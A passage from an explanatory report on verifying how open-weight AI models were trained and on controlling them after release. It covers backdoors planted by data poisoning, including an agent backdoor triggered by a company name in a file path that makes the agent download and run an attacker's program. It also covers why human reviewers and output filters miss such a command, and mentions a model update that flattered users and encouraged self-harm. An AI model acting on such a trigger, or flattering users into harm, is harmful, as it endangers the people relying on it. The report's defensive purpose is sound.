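The exact match is strong evidence that Gensyn used the published data, but it does not show that the data is clean. Most of the data comes from public web collections, which may contain poison. Auditors also have to rely on Gensyn's proprietary library. If the library contained a hidden operation, every auditor who used it would reproduce the same result. A second library, written independently to the same rules, would make the check more convincing.

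Fixing the order of the calculations made training about five times slower than with ordinary software, even though Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit numbers for much of the work to reduce the delay. Partly because of this slowdown, they trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model from Ai2. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo. With the same slowdown, the three-month run that Hall describes would take fifteen months. That run also involves roughly 640 times as much arithmetic as OPEN-1B's, judging by the number of weights used per token and the number of tokens.

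Exact repetition also lets a referee settle disputes between trainers with little computation. In *Verde* (2025), a customer pays several trainers to run the same job. If their results differ, the referee finds the first step where they diverged, then the first operation within that step. A referee who halved the range each time would need about 17 comparisons to find the step in a run as long as OPEN-1B's. The method guarantees the right result if at least one trainer is honest, but every trainer must do the whole job, so training takes several times as much computation.

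### A signed log with surprise checks

Liu and Sharma move most of the checking to the trainer's own computers. Their software records short fingerprints of the weights and the data at every step, links the records with hashes and signs them. It also repeats about 1 per cent of steps, chosen at random, while training continues. Outsiders then only have to check the log. They can also ask whether a particular text was in the training data without necessarily seeing the rest of the data. This could help to settle disputes about leaked test questions.

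If the software repeats each step with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is:

1 − 0.99^k

The chance that random checks catch at least one false step is about 92 per cent if there are 250 of them, but only 1 per cent if there is one. Random checks are therefore better at catching poison spread over many steps than a single change logged as an ordinary update. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to train on poison in many separate steps to learn a backdoor, which would make backdoors easier to catch this way.

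The fingerprints are meant to catch weights that somebody swaps or edits between the recorded steps. The software multiplies each block of weights W by a fixed matrix Q and stores a hash of the much smaller result, WQ. Liu and Sharma prove that any edit that leaves WQ unchanged must alter more than a few weights. They also tried to alter a model with 100 million weights without changing its fingerprint, and the check detected every altered version they report.

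The software made training at most 19 per cent slower for a model with 2.02 billion weights, far less than the slowdown for OPEN-1B. But Liu and Sharma measured this over only 100 million tokens and did the tampering tests on the smaller model. The fast version also depends on a signing program that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume the trainer cannot copy, change or imitate it. A determined company would have plenty of time to try, and cryptographers have broken earlier programs that hid their keys in this way.

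### Attested training in protected hardware

In attested training, a processor produces a signed report of what it ran. The developer runs the training program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor hashes the program when it starts and signs the hash with a key certified by the manufacturer. The program adds hashes of the data it receives and the weights it produces. Anyone with the signed report can compare these hashes with those of the published files.

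The user no longer has to trust the developer's account, but has to trust the manufacturer that certified the key. The protected area must also withstand attack. Zingg and colleagues mention side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use. The developer may keep the machine in its own building, and would then have more opportunity than a stranger to attack the hardware.

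So far, researchers have demonstrated attested training only for small models and fine-tuning, mainly because protected areas used to exist only in general-purpose processors. Nvidia now offers them in the graphics processors that developers use for large models. Zingg and colleagues think the size limit may soon disappear.

The table compares the five approaches.

| Method | What the trainer records | Who checks it | What the user must still trust | Largest scale shown |
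|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, data and settings | A verifier who repeats some stretches | That nobody forged the checkpoints | Small image classifiers |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Hashes and a proof of the calculations | Anyone | The cryptography and the proving software | 10 million weights in the system Liu and Sharma cite |
| Verifiable training | Data, code, checkpoints and a hash for every step | Many auditors who repeat single steps | The shared library and the auditors | 1.61 billion weights |
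| Signed log | Fingerprints of weights and data at every step | Software that repeats 1% of steps, then anyone who reads the log | The signing program on the trainer's computer | 2.02 billion weights for speed, 100 million for tampering |
| Attested training | Signed hashes of program, data and weights | Anyone who has all three | The hardware and its manufacturer | Small models and fine-tuning |

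### Letting chance choose the data

All these methods can confirm that a developer used the declared data in the declared order, but the developer may have chosen that data or order to do harm, as in the attacks mentioned in the introduction. For example, Gensyn chose the random seed, 42, that determines OPEN-1B's data order. Nothing suggests a problem with that choice, but a dishonest developer could try many seeds and keep the one that best suited its aims.

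Zingg and colleagues suggest letting a public random number, rather than the developer, determine which documents are used in training and in what order. The developer first commits to a large pool of data by publishing its hash in a public record with a reliable date. A randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers, then supplies the number. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* similarly uses a public seed and the step number to determine the examples used at each step.

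This would also make ordinary poisoning harder to hide. If the draw selected a fifth of the pool, a developer who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to put about 1,250 in the pool, leaving five times as many for investigators to find. A developer could still commit to several pools and publish only the one with the most useful draw, so the rules would have to allow only one commitment per model.

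Random selection might also make honest developers' models worse, because these developers often choose data for its quality and save the best for the end of training. Zingg and colleagues call for research on whether random selection would weaken poisoning without this loss of quality. Outsiders would still need attested training or another way to verify that the developer followed the draw.

### Why full verification needs open data, pipeline and weights

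A report from protected hardware contains hashes, which mean little to somebody without the matching files. If the data is closed, the public learns that the developer trained the model on a dataset with a certain hash, but not what the dataset contained. Publishing a list of web addresses is not enough either, because a dataset rebuilt from the list would have a different hash if any page had changed or disappeared.

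If the pipeline is closed, outsiders cannot tell whether the program that ran added a backdoor at the end of training. If the weights are closed, customers cannot hash them, so the provider could attest one model and serve another. Zingg and colleagues therefore describe public verification by attested training as a benefit specific to fully open models. A developer could show the closed parts to a government auditor in confidence, and the auditor could check them against the attestation report, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

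## What developers, hosts and users can still control after release

If a model later turns out to be dangerous or faulty, somebody has to repair it, withdraw it or limit what it can do, and knowing exactly how the developer trained it is little help. The provider of a closed model can take most of these steps itself. Once the weights are public, either other people hold these controls or nobody does.

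The table shows who holds each control. A host is a company that runs open-weight models on its own computers and sells access to them.

| Control | Closed model | Open weights only | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | The provider, for all users at once | The developer can publish a fix, but each user decides whether to install it | The same, and outsiders can also remove bad data and retrain |
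| Recall | The provider | Nobody; the developer and hubs can only stop new downloads from their own sites | The same |
| Monitoring | The provider | Whoever runs the model, either a host or the user | The same |
| Refusing customers | The provider | Each host, for its own service only | The same |
| Output filters | The provider; customers can add their own | Whoever runs the model | The same |
| Limits on tools | The organisation running the agent, and the provider for any tools it supplies | The organisation running the agent | The same |
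| Choice of data | The provider | The developer for the original training, and anyone who fine-tunes a copy | The same, but outsiders can inspect the original choice and train a model on a different one |

The last two columns are nearly identical because publishing the data and code along with the weights gives nobody a new way to stop misuse. It mainly helps outsiders repair the model, and only those who can afford to train a replacement.

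### Why a patch does not stop misuse

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have reversed because people already had copies.

A developer can still publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but whether this helps depends on whom the flaw endangers. Zingg and colleagues explain that a security flaw in ordinary software usually endangers the people running the program. They have a reason to install the patch, and each one who does leaves attackers with fewer targets. Someone using a model to plan an attack on another person has no such reason and will keep the old copy.

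Suppose a million people run a model with a fault that lets hostile web pages take control of it. If 99 per cent of them install a fix, 990,000 users are now safe from that fault. The same uptake would achieve very little if the fault let people get help with a biological weapon, because anyone who wants that help can keep using the faulty version.

Like ordinary software faults, backdoors usually harm the people who run the model or depend on it, so those people would want a fix. Programmers can repair most software security holes by changing a few lines of code, but further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Zingg and colleagues conclude that the only certain way to remove a known fault is to retrain the model from scratch. Even a retrained model could produce other unsafe answers, because it generates new text each time.

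Delivering the fix is also difficult. App stores and automatic updates distribute software patches, but models have no established equivalent. People who run a model offline may never hear about a fix, and those who have fine-tuned it may find that the fix breaks their version. Correcting a Qwen model, for example, would not fix any of the 170,000 derivatives on Hugging Face until their makers rebuilt them.

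### Decisions before release

The developer has the most control just before it publishes the weights. It can test the model under hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and it can release the model in stages or not publish it.

Z.AI, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3, the model that led open-weight models in computer security in October 2026, in stages. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, the company was worried about harmful uses and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through an interface, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

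Staged release lets a developer learn from each stage while it can still change its plans. It could also give security teams time to find vulnerabilities in their own software before attackers have the model. But customers who use a model through an interface cannot freely alter it, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what people will do with the weights. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute therefore recommends audits in which testers have full access to the model and can fine-tune it. It rates these audits and the filtering of training data among the most important measures available. The ratings are its own researchers' best guesses, and the institute took part in the main study that supports filtering.

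A developer could also stop short of full release and give the weights only to approved researchers or companies. This preserves some of the benefits of outside research, but one leaked copy is enough to make the weights public. Suppose each approved user has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking them, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is:

20 users: 1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 10 per cent

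1,000 users: 1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99 per cent

Restricted access is therefore more realistic for a small group of auditors than for a large research community.

### Hubs and hosting companies

A hub can scan uploads for malware and remove models that break its rules. Removing a harmful model does not affect existing copies, but the UK AI Security Institute thinks it is worthwhile because it slows the model's spread. The institute also suggests that developers release a safer replacement, so that the old version becomes obsolete sooner. This should work for most users, who just want a good model, but is unlikely to persuade someone who kept the old version because it was unsafe.

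Developers can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research finding that these restrictions often disappear when people alter a model and upload it again. A hub could require uploaders to keep them, though a malicious user would ignore the licence.

Hosts have more control than hubs because they handle the requests themselves. A host can check who its customers are, filter what they send and receive, and close their accounts. These controls cover a lot of use. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that 60 per cent of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so few people can run them at home. But a malicious user with enough money can rent processors and run a private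 copy, or look for a host that does not check its customers.

Researchers have developed several ways to trace models after release. Some compare a copy's weights with those of known models to identify its source. Others hide an identifying pattern, called a watermark, in the weights before release or in the text and pictures the model produces. People can remove or avoid all of these with some effort. The UK AI Security Institute compares tracing to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though criminals can wear gloves. It thinks the main obstacle to wider use is building the methods into model hubs.

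Tracing can show that a harmful copy came from a particular model, but not how many people are using that copy or what for. Developers can infer some of this from how people misuse similar closed models and which altered copies appear on hubs. The provider of a closed model has much better evidence because it can read its own logs, though it may not know what customers do with the answers.

### Stopping a command from an undetected backdoor

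Organisations that run a model can limit what it does even if they know nothing about its training. The agent backdoor made by Hu and colleagues is a good test of these limits. When the largest poisoned model read a file path containing a certain company's name, it issued a command to download and run an attacker's program about half the time. The table assumes that nobody ever found the poison.

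| Control | Effect on the hostile command | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the file's hash and format | None | The file is genuine, because the backdoor was there before release |
| Blocking internet access except to approved sites | The download fails | The attacker may be able to use an approved site |
| Allowing only certain commands | The command fails if the agent may not run new programs | Some agents have to install software |
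| Isolating the agent from passwords and private files | The program runs but finds little to steal | The agent may need some of those files for its work |
| Asking a person to approve risky actions | The command waits for a decision | The person may approve it |
| Filtering the agent's output | The filter may recognise the command and block it | The command may look like an ordinary installation |
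| Keeping logs | None at the time, but investigators can trace the attack later | The damage may already be done |

Blocking internet access is the strongest of these controls against this backdoor because the attack has to reach the attacker's server. The block works even if nobody recognises the command as hostile. It is less useful for an agent that has to download software from public sites where anyone can upload files.

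Human approval is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the agent encounters the trigger ten times, issues the command half the time, and the reviewer stops nine out of ten hostile commands. Each encounter then has a 5 per cent chance of leading to an attack, and the chance of at least one attack is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 per cent

A reviewer who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands a day may do worse. This backdoor is especially hard to spot because a download looks normal when a user has asked for help setting up a computer.

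An output filter has the same difficulty. If the filter is itself a language model, it should also come from a different developer, since a model trained on the same poisoned corpus might have learned to treat the command as normal. Filters that developers publish with their models may not help against a backdoor, because they are usually designed to catch harmful requests and answers.

These controls work better together because they have different weaknesses. An attacker who puts the program on an approved site gets past the internet block but still finds no passwords in an isolated environment. DoorDash, an American delivery company that uses Chinese open-weight models, told congressional investigators that it combines several such controls. According to Uren, it treats everything the model reads, writes or proposes to do as untrusted, checks the hashes of model files, accepts only safe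 file formats and uses overlapping guardrails. Treating proposed actions as untrusted would matter most here. This is the company's own description, and the investigators' report does not mention any test with a backdoored model.

Other backdoors would work despite all these limits. An agent that secretly writes insecure code needs no internet access or unusual commands, because a programmer will later use the code outside the isolated environment. The best defence is to review and test the code as carefully as a stranger's code. Limits on tools also don't stop a model from giving biased advice.

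An organisation can also impose most of these limits on an agent that uses a closed model. But the provider of a closed model can block the command for every customer after the first reported attack, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a warning, which users may not read.

### The comparison with open-source software

Zingg and colleagues reject most of the argument that openness makes models more secure, as it does software. Supporters of open models often make this argument, usually on the grounds that more people can look for faults.

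Even for software, the evidence that openness improves security is mixed. Openness lets people look for faults but doesn't ensure that anyone will. One comparison found no significant difference in the number or severity of security holes between open and closed programs, and in other cases holes in open programs went unnoticed for years.

Models are much harder to inspect than code because nobody can read billions of weights and see what they do, as a programmer can with code. Outsiders also cannot rebuild a large model to check its origin, which weakens the argument that publication deters dishonest developers.

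Zingg and colleagues also argue that attackers may search harder than defenders for weaknesses in a model. Finding one depends largely on how much computing power someone is willing to use. An attacker benefits directly from finding a weakness, but a volunteer who finds the same one may have no way to fix it.

Public inspection works best for the software in a release, such as loading scripts, because outsiders can read it and report anything malicious. Outsiders can also find mistakes in published data if they know what to look for, as they did with the leaked logic puzzles in Olmo 3.

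Open weights have security benefits even if some faults are never found. They allow outside research, which has also helped to protect closed models. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own computers without sending private data to a provider, and can keep a version that works. Zingg and colleagues mention that the American government temporarily imposed export controls on two closed Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. No government or company could have cut off access to a model that users had already downloaded.

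The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that security teams that run a model themselves can respond to attacks faster and depend less on a few providers. In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in its response to a security incident. This case shows that open models have practical uses in defence, but not how often they help defenders or how that compares with the help they give attackers.

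The benefits and harms also fall on different people. An organisation that runs a model privately gains privacy and independence, while the victims of misuse may never have used the model. Zingg and colleagues advise users to consider how far they trust the developer, what they need the model for and whether they have the skills to secure it, rather than recommending one level of openness for everyone. This is sensible advice for users, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should publish a model that could endanger other people.

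### The dispute over publishing powerful models

Anthropic, which does not publish the weights of its Claude models, wants governments to review powerful models before release. The Straits Times article *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory safety reviews of both open and closed models. Earlier, in April 2026, the company announced that Mythos, a closed model, was very good at finding security holes. It warned that such abilities would soon spread to people who might not use them safely, and that the consequences could be severe.

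Mandatory reviews could hinder Anthropic's open-weight competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in the proposal. However, its own models would also have to pass them. The proposal also makes sense for open-weight models, because a government cannot withdraw one after release.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and other technology leaders say open-weight models are good for the long-term development of AI and improve its security, The Straits Times reports. Nvidia has an interest in open models because it publishes models and sells the processors that people need to run them. Other supporters emphasise competition and cost. According to Uren, a November 2026 report by Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee and by the House committee on China found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The report warned about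 security risks from Chinese models, and one of its main recommendations was to build up American open-weight models as an alternative. Uren supports that recommendation but finds the report vague about the risks.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, has argued that the dangers of open-weight models in computer security were exaggerated. In autumn 2026 he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more security incidents after such a leak, but not a sudden jump in risk. He thought GLM-5.3 had since reached the same threshold of ability as Mythos, and he saw little evidence that much had changed in the more than a month that its weights had been public.

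Developers then disclosed a rush of critical security holes in widely used software, in what people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote on 30 October that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and noted that he was not a security expert. He thought people would manage the repairs, but doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change in how the whole industry works with software.

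Lambert, for example, describes an experiment in which Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. He points out that an attacker would still have to get victims to visit the site. But many criminals already know how to do that, and the model supplied the step that needs the most expertise, which is finding the vulnerability.

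A month without visible harm is weak evidence of safety, because attacks can go unnoticed for a long time. The October disclosures are also weak evidence of harm from open models, because defenders find and report security holes too, and some may have used closed models to do so. It would be more informative to know how many real attacks used an open-weight model and whether the attackers could have succeeded without it, but these data are hard to collect because private use leaves no central record.

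### Duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Article 53 exempts developers of some open models from some of these duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its design and use. A licence that allows only non-commercial use would not qualify.

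The exemption does not require open data or an open pipeline, so a model with only open weights can qualify. Its developer does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must keep for regulators, or the information they must give to companies building on the model. The developer must still adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Outsiders may learn something about the data from this summary, but it is far too general to help them find poisoned data.

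The exemption ends if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model. A common estimate of the number of operations is:

6 × weights used for each token × training tokens

For the 535-billion-weight Marin model mentioned earlier, this gives:

6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴

That is about a quarter of the limit, so even a very large open model can stay below it. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

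Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and attack their own models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. These duties also apply to open-weight models, but some are hard to carry out after release. A developer cannot report incidents it never hears about, and protecting weights from theft has little point once anyone can download them.

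The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains that somebody who alters a model takes on a developer's duties when the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use one third of the original training computation as a rough threshold for such a change. Removing a model's refusals with a few hours of fine-tuning would take far less computation, so the test fits large retraining projects better than the changes that most weaken safeguards.

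Zingg and colleagues worry that lighter duties may also reduce scrutiny of open models. Developers get the exemption for publishing, but they may not publish enough for outsiders to do the checks that regulators would otherwise have done.

### Testing policy in the United States

The United States has no general duty to submit open-weight models for testing before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that set up a voluntary programme in which developers give the government early access to powerful models so that officials can test their abilities in computer security. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to prepare classified tests and decide which models were powerful enough to qualify, according to McDermott's *New executive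 order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order expressly does not create a licence or permit for releasing models, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*.

The programme at first left out open-weight models; Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that it covered only closed ones. The choice was odd on security grounds, but the administration may have had other reasons. The Straits Times quotes national cyber director Sean Cairncross as saying that open-source models had a "tremendous role" to play and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation.

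About a week later, WIRED reported that the White House planned to add open models once they became as capable as the leading closed ones. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) described this as a reversal, or at least a softening, of the earlier position. The Russian report *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026) said that the White House had published no threshold, list of models or start date, so developers had no duty to take part. It added that even a model that passed would need further tests wherever an organisation used it, because the risks also depend on the agent's tools, data access and network permissions.

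In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finished the programme's rules in August but had not released them, so outsiders could not check the details. Even if the rules now cover open models, the programme is voluntary, and Chinese developers may have little reason to give an American security agency early access.

Later American measures are not specific to open weights. In October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that several large companies have also signed an accord with the White House, agreeing to hire outside auditors by the end of December and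 set minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which all publish some open-weight models, but not the Chinese developers of many of the leading ones.

### The November 2026 framework for open-weight developers

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary guidance for developers whose open-weight models approach or match the most capable models in dangerous fields. Developers who follow it place each model in one of three zones before release.

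A model belongs in the green zone if its risk would be broadly acceptable even with its safeguards removed. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and then watch for problems. If a model is in the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release it in stages. A model in the red zone has crossed a threshold set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons, and the developer should suspend its release.

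The framework sets these lines lower for open-weight models than for closed models of the same ability, because the developer of an open model cannot rely on monitoring or account bans. It asks developers to judge a model by what a well-equipped attacker could make it do after fine-tuning, and to consider where people will use it, who might misuse it and how well society could withstand the harm. It also asks them to repeat the affected tests after any major change to a model's data, training, tools or method of release.

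The framework gives no formula for combining these considerations, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. It also leaves open who is responsible when someone alters a published model to cause harm. If a developer discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework can only recommend that hubs, hosts and others act.

Z.AI helped write these rules and also publishes models they cover. Its technical knowledge makes the advice more practical, but the company has a commercial interest in where the boundaries between zones are. Because the framework is voluntary, Z.AI decides for itself which zone its next model belongs in.
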